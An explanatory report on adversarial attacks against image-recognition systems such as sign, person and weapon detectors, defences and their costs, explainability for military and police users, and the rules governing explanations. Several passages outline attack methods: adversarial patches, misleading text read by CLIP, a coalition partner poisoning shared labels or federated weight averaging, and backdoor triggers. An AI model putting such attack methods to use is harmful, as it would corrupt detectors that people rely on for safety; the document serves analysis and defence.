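*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. A broader test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), suggests that such successes don't carry over well from one product to another. The researchers tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four recent car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested their attacks on recognition models the attacks had not been designed for. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car model and worked in every run, so the average understates that model's vulnerability.

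Three of the four models stored a sign after detecting it for as little as one second, and kept it in memory until the car had passed. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once. Suppose there are ten such moments and they are independent. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment succeeds overall in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of cases. An attack with a 10% chance of creating a false sign at each moment succeeds in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

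A weapon detector that raises an alarm after a single detection is likewise easier to trigger falsely than to evade. Requiring several detections in a row protects better against false alarms but gives an attacker more chances to prevent a correct one.

### Person detectors in 2025 and 2026

Many weapon systems detect people first, so their reliability depends partly on how well person detectors withstand attack. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 detectors by inserting 94 printed-style patches into photographs. Without a defence, the average AP50 for people was only 30.7, and it varied widely by detector, from 4.6 for DDETR to 65.1 for YOLOv7. This was a worst-case test, because the researchers designed the patches with full access to the detectors.

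The researchers also printed 30 patches and filmed them with a phone. The patches lost much of their effect with distance, and the score for people rose from about 60 close to the camera to 85 at 9 metres. Many security cameras watch people from more than 9 metres away, but a camera above an entrance may not.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that its patches greatly lowered the scores of seven detectors on two collections of photographs. The patches worked best against the detector design they were made for. Newer attacks therefore still work on common detectors, although most of the scores come from patches inserted digitally. The paper also demonstrates a printed patch.

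Vision-language models can also be deceived by words in an image, because they can read. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten note with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP labelled the apple an iPod. One of the recent congestion systems described earlier relies on CLIP, so its developers should check whether words on a lorry or billboard change the result.

### One compromised partner in a coalition

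Partners in a coalition share models, data or both, and each may let an attacker reach the others.

If all partners use the same detector, an enemy who captures one copy can design a white-box attack that works against all of them. Using different detectors would reduce this risk, since attacks usually work less well on models they were not designed for. But the partners would then have to train and test several systems, and some would have to use a less accurate one.

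Shared labels let a compromised partner mislead the others without accessing their computers. Under the London team's formula for soft labels, two votes for "congested" give a picture a label of 3/4. If a compromised partner adds four votes for "uncongested", the label falls to 3/8, and everyone's model learns that the jam is probably a clear road. Allowing each partner only one vote per picture would limit the damage: with two honest partners and one dishonest, the label would be 3/5.

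Partners who can't share their pictures may train a model together by sending proposed changes to its weights to a server, which averages them. Suppose four partners propose to raise a weight by 0.1 and a compromised one proposes to lower it by 2.4. The average is (4 × 0.1 − 2.4) / 5 = −0.4, so the weight falls even though four of the five partners proposed to raise it. The median is still 0.1, but using it also discards the proposals of an honest partner whose data is unusual, such as the only one with pictures of snow.

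A backdoor is the hardest kind of poisoning to find. It makes a model behave normally until a particular mark appears in the picture. The source tag in the horse photographs acted as an accidental backdoor. A partner who tests an ally's model on her own pictures can check its general accuracy but is unlikely to find a backdoor unless her pictures happen to contain the mark. Storing the uncertainty of each result, as the DAIS architecture does, doesn't solve this problem either, because a poisoned model can give a wrong label with a high confidence score.

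### Decoys and camouflage

In the Second World War, the Allies used inflatable tanks to make German reconnaissance see forces that weren't there. Deceiving an image classifier with a decoy or a camouflage net requires no knowledge of the model, and the same object can also deceive the analyst who checks the detection. An adversarial sticker may fool the model while a person still sees an ordinary banana. Anyone can print copies of the sticker, but it may stop working when the developer updates the model.

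*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that covering a stop sign with a bag or knocking it over takes less effort and expertise than designing stickers that make a classifier misread it. Simple methods also work against weapon detectors, since a toy gun can cause a false alarm and a coat hides a pistol from an ordinary camera. A school choosing a detector should worry about these methods first. Adversarial patterns are a more realistic concern for an army whose opponent has engineers, time and perhaps a captured copy of the model.

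### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training adds attacked pictures, with their correct labels, to the training data. When Goodfellow and his co-authors did this with handwritten digits, the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Errors on ordinary digits also fell slightly, but digits are an easy case. On small colour photographs, Aleksander Madry and colleagues found in 2017 that adversarial training lowered a network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from about 95% to 87%, and the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked pictures. *PBCAT* (2025) applies adversarial training to object detectors that face physical attacks.

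If attacks are rare, the benefit of a defence against them can be outweighed by even a small loss of ordinary accuracy. In the illustrative calculation for Baltimore County, a defence that doubled the software's error rate would add 1,498 false alarms a year, even if nobody attacked the system.

Other defences look for a patch and erase it before the detector runs. NutNet, the best of those that Zheng and colleagues tested, raised the average score for detecting people from 30.7 to 76.5. PAD came close at 76.1 but took about 30 seconds per picture, far too long for a live alarm. When the researchers filmed printed patches, PAD also tended to mistake people for patches, a serious fault in a system meant to find people.

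These defences work best on attacks that resemble the ones their developers trained them on. With one defence, called SAC, the score for people wearing a pattern it had not been trained on was 4.2. The score rose to 71.3 after SAC was retrained on a wider range of patches, which still excluded that pattern. Attackers who know the defence can also design around it, and Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks got past many of the defences. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports the same problem with clothing in the physical world.

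A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated bound can change the result. The proof is short for the linear congestion classifier. Changing every pixel by at most 1/255 can move the total by no more than 5.96, so a label is safe if the total is above 5.96 or below −5.96. The empty road's total is −3, so its label is not guaranteed. Proofs for deep networks are much harder, and proofs against patch attacks depend on assumptions about the number and size of the patches.

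Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences on the YOLOv3 detector, with one patch on each person. These scored 68.5 and 69.2, compared with 87.4 for NutNet and 32.2 with no defence. The comparison slightly favours NutNet because it uses a known attack, whereas a certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the certificate is void if the attacker uses a larger patch than it was designed for.

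A second type of sensor can help because a pattern designed to deceive an ordinary camera may have no effect on a thermal one. The drawback depends on how the system combines the two sensors' results. Suppose a camera detects 90% of guns and a thermal sensor detects 80%, each wrongly flags one in 1,000 unarmed people as armed, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for an alarm | Guns found | False alarms per million unarmed people | To hide a gun, an attacker must fool | To cause a false alarm, he must fool |
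|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 90% | 1,000 | The camera | The camera |
| Either sensor reports a gun | 98% | 1,999 | Both sensors | Either sensor |
| Both sensors report a gun | 72% | 1 | Either sensor | Both sensors |

The actual gains would be smaller because real errors are rarely independent. For example, a crowd can block both sensors' view of a gun. In traffic monitoring, a second source is often already available, such as a street camera, which would have exposed Weckert's false jam in Berlin.

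## Who is owed an explanation, and what the rules require

A weapon alert may be correct, a simple error or caused by a deliberate attack on the detector, and the confidence score can't show which. The officer who receives the alert therefore has good reason to want an explanation, as do the engineer who has to repair the detector, the investigator who reviews a shooting and the man the guards fired at. But they need different information at different times, and few of them have a legal right to any of it.

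### Six roles

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that nobody can judge whether a system is interpretable without naming the person who has to interpret it. They call the information that a system gives about the cause of its output an explanation, and the understanding that somebody gains from it an interpretation. A picture with the important pixels coloured in may tell an engineer a great deal and a guard very little. They distinguish six roles:

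- Creators own, design or build the system.
- Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs.
- Executors make decisions using what the operators tell them.
- Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect.
- Data-subjects are the people whose personal data trained the model.
- Examiners test, audit or investigate the system.

One person can have several roles. A driver who plans a route on his phone is operator, executor and decision-subject, so he can turn round if the app is wrong. London's traffic controllers receive alerts and act on them. In a mission to kill or capture someone, different people hold these roles. Analysts operate the system, a commander gives the order, and a tribunal may examine it afterwards. The commander may never see the picture, and the decision-subject sees nothing. Tomsett and colleagues describe him as "the target, or agent identified as the target",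 which allows for mistaken identity.

Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, group people by their reasons for wanting an explanation. Developers want to improve their product, theorists want to understand neural networks, "ethicists" want to check fairness and accountability, and users want to decide what to do and justify it. The paper connects these motives with software engineering's distinction between verification, which checks that developers built the system correctly, and validation, which checks that it was the right system to build. A rifle detector that relies on the rifle's shape and ignores the background would do well on verification but could fail validation in a district where most farmers carry rifles.

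*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises such schemes for treating roles as fairly fixed and for confusing a person's expertise with what she needs to know. An auditor with little technical training may want the same picture-by-picture detail as a developer. People also change roles during an event. The principal of Kenwood High School, for example, went from bystander to decision-maker when she reported the alert to the police. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) found that practitioners' needs also change as they plan, build and deploy a model, and that they decide what counts as interpretable partly by negotiating with one another.

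### One alert and the questions it raises

Suppose a British camera near a shared military base reports a man with a rifle at a confidence score of 0.91. A British analyst sees the alert and passes it to the American officer in command of the guards. The man is actually a surveyor with a tripod on his shoulder. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Person | Question | Time available | What would answer it |
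|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which part of the picture produced the label, and will this happen again? | Days or weeks | The frame, the model version, and similar pictures with and without a rifle |
| Operator (the analyst) | Is that a rifle? | Seconds | The whole frame, a close-up of the object and the next few frames |
| Commander | Is he armed and dangerous, and what else could this be? | Seconds to minutes | The analyst's judgement, the false-alarm rate at this gate and a second source |
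| Investigator | Who knew what, and when? | Months | Timed records of the picture, the messages and the orders |
| Coalition partner | Can we rely on an ally's detector here? | Days beforehand, seconds during the alert | Tests in similar conditions and a list of known weaknesses |
| Person detected | What do they think I'm holding? Later, why did they shoot at me? | Seconds, then years | A shouted warning, and later the picture and the reasons for the decision |

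Only the developer's question is mainly about the model. The analyst wants to know what the man is carrying, and a sharper picture would probably help her more than any description of the neural network. An explanation could still direct her to the right part of the picture, where she might notice that the supposed rifle is a tripod.

The six-role scheme has no separate role for coalition partners, because a partner may own the camera, operate it or act on its alerts. But partners often can't inspect the model, so they depend more on what the owner tells them.

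### Demands on an explanation

The developer needs an explanation that is faithful to the model. If a saliency map highlighted the tripod when the model had relied on the man's green jacket, she would add tripods to the training data, and the false alarms on jackets would continue.

The analyst and the commander need the explanation before they act, because an explanation given after the guards have fired is useful only to the investigator.

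An explanation should also be stable under small changes. If the surveyor takes half a step and the score stays at 0.91, the coloured area should not jump from the tripod to the gatepost, because the analyst wouldn't know which explanation to believe. But if the model itself switches to a different cue between two nearly identical frames, a faithful explanation has to change too. Preece and colleagues warned that many explanation methods were unstable or unreliable, and that an explanation that makes the system look alien can reduce people's trust in it.

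The commander needs to know how uncertain the alert is, but the confidence score covers only part of that uncertainty. *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams* (Braines, Cerutti and colleagues, 2020) lists other sources, including the camera's position and quality, any delay in its feed, and doubts about the ally who supplies it. The model's label may also mislead. In one example, a model trained to recognise general human activities repeatedly labelled footage from a nightclub camera as "shotput" and "hammer throw". A user who knew the camera could mark both labels as normal so that later steps ignored them, but an officer seeing "hammer throw" for the first time might be alarmed.

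The investigator and the surveyor need a record of the frame, the model version, the threshold, the scores, the explanation as the analyst saw it, and the time of each message and order. If a detector misses a gun, it creates no alert to save, so an investigator would also need the ordinary footage.

An ally needs an explanation that the camera's owner can safely share, and this demand is often the hardest to combine with the others.

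### Where the demands conflict

Detailed explanations can take longer to compute because some methods run the detector again on many altered copies of the picture. At 0.02 seconds a run, 1,000 copies processed one after another take 20 seconds, in which time a walking man covers nearly 30 metres. The system could send the analyst a marked picture at once and save the frame so that an engineer can compute the slower explanation later. This works only if the owner also keeps the exact version of the model.

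Listing every uncertainty may overload the person who has to decide, as Braines and colleagues recognise, but leaving them out is also dangerous. Suppose there is a 91% chance that the object is a rifle and an 80% chance that the man is still where the delayed video shows him. If he is armed, there is a 50% chance that he is hostile. If the delay is independent of the rest, the chance that a hostile armed man is standing there is 0.91 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 36%, so a commander who sees only the 91% figure is badly misled.

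An explanation can also be too convincing. An analyst who expects a rifle and sees the surveyor's tripod coloured red may take the colour as confirmation. Preece and colleagues recommend including counterfactual cases to counter this bias. In the surveyor example, these could be similar pictures that the model labelled differently.

Openness conflicts with secrecy because explaining one detection may help somebody evade the next. If an enemy learns that the model relies on a gun's barrel, he can wrap it in cloth. The marked picture may also reveal the camera's position. Braines and colleagues describe an arrangement in which an ally could insist on a delay before sharing video from a drone whose location is secret. A one-minute delay could make the video useless to the guards but would hardly matter to an investigator.

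Preece and colleagues proposed a single explanation with three layers, from which each person can take what they need. The first layer, traceability, links the explanation to the model's inner workings. The second, justification, relates the output to things a user would recognise in the picture. The third, assurance, refers to the policies and background knowledge people need to be confident in the system.

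Preece and Cerutti illustrate the layers with an example in which cameras detect sudden "violent" movement in a public market. The system fetches recent sound recordings, which contain rhythmic chanting, and somebody with local knowledge recognises a harmless dance. Traceability would mark the movements and sounds that mattered most. If the software had concluded by itself that the scene was a dance, justification would give the grounds for that conclusion. Assurance would show that the system had considered both aggressive and harmless activity.

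The conflict over secrecy remains even with the package. If the first layer is secret, an ally who receives the other two can't check whether the reasons match what the model computed. She has to rely on the owner's word or test the detector herself.

### United States military rules

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, whose latest known text dates from January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define what is appropriate. The controls must also be readily understandable to trained operators and give transparent feedback on the system's status. An operator must therefore be able to see what the weapon is doing, but the directive doesn't entitle her to know why the system gave something a particular label.

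The directive would cover a drone that picks out armed men and fires at them. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons, so the camera at the base gate probably falls outside it, even though a guard may shoot in response to its alert.

The department's 2020 ethical principles for AI are broader. The "traceable" principle requires relevant staff to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". The methods, data sources and documentation must also be open to audit. A developer could meet this requirement with good records of the training data and design, even if nobody knew why the model had labelled a tripod as a rifle.

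On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September and requires a review every year. It is unclear whether the department has issued the new version. The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not list explainability or traceability. Controllability means that people can monitor a system's operation and results and correct it, which may not require knowing why it produced a given output.

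The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties, and requires standard methods for testing and verifying AI. But it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so the surveyor could not use it to obtain an explanation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

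In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the text, and NDTV published their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use. It also foresees systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. The person monitoring such a system would need the explanation while she could still stop the action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

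Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), he said people would need to be confident that the AI would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". An explanation could support that confidence, but so could a long record of tests without serious errors.

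MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since 8 September 2026, a Pentagon rule has required teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. An investigator would want the same information about a weapon detector, but the rule concerns AI as a programming tool, so the required records may not include it.

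### NATO and the United Kingdom

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its strategy in 2024. Under the principle of explainability and traceability, AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with checks by NATO, its member states or both. The principles are political commitments, so neither the analyst nor the surveyor could enforce them in court.

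JSP 936, a policy that Britain's Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, comes closer to requiring an explanation of a single alert. It puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022, including one called "understanding". That principle requires relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and designers must build in the means for this. The analyst at the base is surely a relevant person, and the alert is an output. But a marked picture and a measured false-alarm rate might give her an appropriate understanding without showing which pixels affected the model's output.

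The policy applies to British defence staff, but the American commander works under US rules. Britain may therefore have to help its analyst understand the alert but have no similar duty to the commander who acts on it. Allies could settle this in their agreement to share the camera.

### Reviews of new weapons

Additional Protocol I is the treaty that contains the rules on distinction and precautions. Under Article 36, a state that has joined the treaty must determine whether international law would prohibit, in some or all circumstances, the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops or acquires. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews new weapons under its own policies.

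A reviewer has to predict how the weapon will behave. If a drone selects people by looking for rifles, she needs to know how often it mistakes other objects for rifles, and whether it can recognise surrender. She therefore needs reliable test results, and explanations may help her find weaknesses the tests missed. But she reviews the weapon as a type, usually before anyone uses it, so Article 36 doesn't require anyone to explain a particular detection afterwards. It doesn't require states to publish their reviews either.

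Software makes these reviews harder. A model that its developer retrains every month would change several times during a six-month review, and the treaty doesn't specify how large a change makes a weapon new. It is also debatable whether a camera that only alerts a guard is a means of warfare.

US counter-drone policy now favours quick reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and passive sensors and other systems that aren't weapons should not face extensive review. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth later issued a corrected copy. The memo doesn't cover cameras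 that look for armed people, but if the department treated them like passive sensors, a detector whose alerts regularly lead to shootings could get very little legal scrutiny.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In 2019 its members endorsed 11 guiding principles. One is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't be transferred to a machine. The principles aren't binding, and no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

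A group of experts had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. Its drafts have used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Some campaigners want a treaty that guarantees "meaningful human control", and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. A single government can block a stronger rule because the group must work by consensus.

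The table compares the military rules.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Must anyone explain a single detection? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | The Defense Department, for weapon systems | No, but operators must be able to understand the controls and see the system's status |
| US "traceable" principle | The Defense Department, as policy | No, but staff must understand the technology and be able to audit it |
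| NATO principle | Allies, as a political commitment | Not expressly |
| UK JSP 936 | British defence staff, as policy | Perhaps, because relevant people must understand outputs |
| Article 36 | States that joined the protocol, as law | No |
| UN guiding principles | Nobody, in law | No |

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the base camera is exempt. It would lose that exemption if the army lent it to the police for a football match.

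Of the systems the Act permits, those it classes as high-risk face the strictest rules. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, guard against automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 12 requires the systems to keep logs automatically.

Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation bases a decision that affects them on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the process and the main elements of the decision. The organisation might meet this requirement by describing the alert, the review and its reasons for calling the police, and would not necessarily have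 to explain which pixels led to the alert.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Article 86 covers only the listed uses, so it is unlikely to help anyone before December 2027.

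A camera that detects guns without identifying people is hard to place on that list.

| Annex III entry | Does a gun-only camera fit? |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Probably not, because it doesn't identify people or sort them by sensitive traits such as race |
| Education | Probably not, because the entry on monitoring students' behaviour covers only tests |
| Law enforcement | Perhaps, if "armed person" counts as an assessment of the risk that someone will commit a crime |
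| Critical infrastructure | Probably not, unless the camera is a safety component of, for example, the electricity supply |

The law-enforcement entry gives the best argument for including the camera, but detecting an object differs from predicting whether the person holding it will commit a crime. That entry might not cover a school's own guards anyway. On the most natural reading, the list does not include a camera that detects only guns, so a student whom police hold at gunpoint after a false alarm might have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

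Adding facial recognition would change this, because remote identification of people by their faces is on the list. In most cases the Act requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and it largely bans police from using such identification live in public places. There are good reasons to regulate identification strictly, but a gun alert endangers the student whether or not the system identifies him.

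The list of high-risk systems includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. A system that closes a tunnel lane after a crash could therefore be high-risk, but one that only reports queues to a controller probably isn't. Article 86 excludes everything listed under critical infrastructure, including road traffic, so drivers have no right to an explanation in either case.

European data protection law may fill part of the gap, since cameras usually record recognisable people. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of significant decisions that a machine makes alone. A school could argue that this right does not apply because a guard reviews every alert, but the argument would be weaker if the guard approved nearly all of them. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score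 can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it.

### American rules for police and schools

The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI output for an arrest, search or seizure. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a recent revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive even this ban, after documenting the reasons, if the waiver is consistent with the law and government-wide policy. The policy requires human oversight when AI output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as civil rights or safety.

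These rules don't bind a county police force, and the ban on relying on the software alone may be easy to satisfy. An officer who glances at the picture for two seconds and agrees with the software can claim to have complied. The policy would protect people better if it required the reviewer to see the whole frame and record what she recognised in it.

State laws on weapon detection in schools have mostly dealt with funding and equipment. In 2024 Kansas legislators set aside $5 million for gun-detection software and required it to recognise at least 300 subclasses of firearm, among other conditions. Governor Laura Kelly vetoed the conditions, which only one company met. Schools would have learned nothing about false alarms from the number of subclasses. New York's education commissioner banned facial recognition in schools in 2023, but the ban concerns identification, so a camera that detects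 only guns raises a separate question, as it does in Europe.

A federal law on student records may let parents inspect a picture that a school keeps in their child's file. The law generally exempts records that a school's police unit creates for law enforcement, and it does not require the school to explain the detection. A state could address this by requiring schools to save every alert, publish their false-alarm rates and, when police stop a student, give that student the picture and the time of each decision.

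### Explaining the model and accounting for the decision

An explanation of the model would show why the surveyor's tripod received a score of 0.91, while an account of the decision would establish who ordered the guards to fire, what they knew and whether they could have waited. A complete explanation of the model can leave the decision unexplained. The police would not have learned from even a perfect explanation of the Kenwood alert that safety officials had already cancelled it. In the strike on the school in Minab, the main error was an outdated record, so a saliency map would not have helped.

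Courts and investigators mostly want an account of the decision. American police who stop someone must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts", a standard the Supreme Court set in Terry v. Ohio in 1968. In Florida v. J.L. (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched him and found one, but the Court held the search unlawful because nothing showed that the caller was reliable. The Court left open whether less evidence might be enough in a school.

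A weapon alert is stronger evidence than an anonymous call in one respect, because it comes with a picture that officers can check. If judges still treat the two similarly, they will want to know how often the system's alerts are correct and whether the officers looked at the picture, and neither question requires an explanation of the neural network.

Human rights law can also require an investigation after a military operation. In Al-Skeini v. United Kingdom (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had failed to properly investigate the deaths of several Iraqi civilians during its occupation of Basra. If the guards in the example shot the surveyor in similar circumstances, his family could demand an independent inquiry but would have no specific right to know how the detector worked.

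Some researchers think that testing matters more than explanation. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors had used aspirin and lithium for decades without knowing how they worked, because experience and trials showed that the drugs worked. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current methods could not reliably explain the individual decisions of medical AI systems, and that thorough validation was a better way to make the systems safe.

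The argument is strong for the commander at the gate. If she knows that 95 of the last 100 alerts from this camera were false, she has a better reason to wait than a coloured patch on one picture. Records also need little storage. A school district that saves a 10-megabyte clip for each of 12 alerts a day would need about 44 gigabytes a year, less than many phones can store.

But medical trials are reliable guides because later patients resemble the people in the trial. A detector may work well at one gate and badly at the next, and no tester can stage every kind of attack. Testing can also miss a misleading cue that appears in both the training and test pictures, such as the tag in the horse photographs. Researchers found that cue by examining which parts of the pictures the classifier used. Similarly, a developer who tested the rifle detector only on soldiers in green jackets could fail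 to notice that it relied on the jackets until it mistook a surveyor for an armed person.

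## How explanations of a detection are produced

A developer who wants to know whether her rifle detector relies on green jackets can either build a model simple enough for people to follow or compute an explanation of a complex model's output afterwards. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls the simple model transparent and the computed explanation post-hoc.

### Transparent models and post-hoc explanations

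Lipton distinguishes three forms of transparency:

- Simulatability means that a person can work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability means that each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training method well enough to prove, for example, that it always reaches the same solution.

Researchers still use this scheme, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does to sort the models it compares.

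The London speed rule is simulatable. A controller with a calculator can check that an average speed of one-third of a pixel per frame on a 30 mph road gives 0.32, which is below the cut-off of 0.4. Harborne and colleagues' system could show her the speed, the limit and the rule. But the speed depends on which cars a neural network found, and that network is not transparent. If the network missed most of a queue, the report would be wrong even though the calculation shown to the controller was correct.

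A simple model isn't always transparent either. Lipton argues that a linear model with very many inputs can be harder to follow than a small neural network. The linear congestion classifier in the earlier example has 101,376 weights, one for each pixel. Nobody could work through them all, and a single pixel's weight has no useful meaning.

Deep networks have none of the three forms of transparency, so their users depend on post-hoc explanations. Lipton compares these to the reasons people give for their own decisions, which can be useful even though nobody can inspect the brain that made them. Post-hoc explanations also let the developer keep the accuracy of a complex model. But they may be wrong about what the model computed, whereas a person can check a simulatable model by hand.

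Papers differ on whether saliency maps are transparent or post-hoc explanations. Harborne and colleagues classify them as transparent because some are computed from signals inside the network. Lipton classifies them as post-hoc, which fits better because the method used in London needs only the model's outputs.

### Covering part of the picture

The simplest way to test what a model relies on is occlusion, which means covering part of the picture and running the model again. The influence of a part is the drop in the score:

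drop = score of the original picture − score with the part covered.

Suppose a classifier examines a picture of a man in a car park and gives these scores for "gun". The numbers are invented.

| Picture | Score for "gun" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | |
| Hand covered | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Background covered | 0.85 | 0.06 |

An operator may conclude that the score for this picture depends much more on the area around the hand than on the background. At a threshold of 0.5, covering the hand would remove the alert, but covering the background would not. This is some evidence that the detector is not relying on a background cue, such as the source tag in the horse photographs.

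If covering a man's hand with a grey patch lowers the model's score for a gun, the operator still can't conclude that he has one. If the model had mistaken a phone for a pistol, covering the phone would lower the score in the same way. The operator also can't tell whether the object, the grip or the angle of the wrist mattered, because the patch hid all three. The patch itself may have caused part of the drop, since a grey square over a hand is unlike anything in the training pictures. A photograph of the same hand holding a phone would be a better comparison, but the operator can't get one during an alert.

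The evidence for congestion is spread over many cars. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a picture of 20 queuing cars scores 0.95 for "congestion". Covering any one car lowers the score to 0.94, while covering all 20 lowers it to 0.08. Someone who covered the cars one at a time would find that none mattered much, although together they produced nearly the whole score. A controller therefore learns more from covering a whole lane. The same problem can arise with weapons if two people are armed, because covering one gun leaves the other visible.

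### LIME and Shapley values

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, covers many parts at once:

1. Divide the picture into patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
2. Make many copies and cover a random selection of patches in each.
3. Run the model on every copy to get its score *f*.
4. Find a linear formula that predicts these scores from which patches are visible.
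5. Colour the patches with the largest weights in that formula.

For *n* patches, the formula is

*g* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*z*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*z*ₙ,

where *z*ᵢ is 1 if patch *i* is visible and 0 if it is covered. LIME chooses the weights *b* to make the sum of *π* × (*f* − *g*)² over all copies as small as possible. The factor *π* is larger for copies that resemble the original, so the formula describes the model only near this one picture. LIME usually also limits the number of patches in the formula to keep it readable.

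Harborne and colleagues applied LIME to the London congestion classifier. LIME coloured areas red if they counted towards "congested" and green if they counted against it. Because LIME covers patches at random, two runs on the same picture can give different maps.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of cooperation. Here the parts of the picture are the players and the score is what they share. Let *v*(*S*) be the score when only the parts in the set *S* are visible. The share of part *i* is

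*φ*ᵢ = the sum, over every set *S* without *i*, of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

This is the average amount that part *i* adds to the score over all the orders in which the parts could be uncovered. Suppose the car park picture scores 0.10 with both the hand and the background covered. The hand adds 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 if it is uncovered first and 0.91 − 0.30 = 0.61 if it is uncovered second, so its share is the average, 0.68. The background adds 0.20 if it is uncovered first and 0.06 if it is uncovered second, so its share is 0.13. The shares add up to 0.81, the difference between 0.91 and 0.10, whereas the two drops in the table add up to 0.67.

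Shapley values also explain the traffic jam better. If the 20 cars are interchangeable, each gets a value of (0.95 − 0.08) / 20, or about 0.04, so a controller can see that they all contributed.

Exact values can take too long to compute because they need a score for each of the 2ⁿ ways to cover *n* parts. At 0.02 seconds per run, ten parts take about 20 seconds, but 50 parts would take more than 700,000 years, so software estimates the values from a sample.

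### Gradients and Grad-CAM

A person with access to the network's weights can avoid most of these repeated runs. The gradient of the output *y* with respect to a pixel *x*ᵢ measures how fast the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The simplest saliency map colours each pixel by the size of its gradient:

*s*ᵢ = |∂*y* / ∂*x*ᵢ|.

The network computes *y* in a forward pass, and a single backward pass then gives the gradients for all the pixels. An attacker can use the same gradients to decide which pixels to change.

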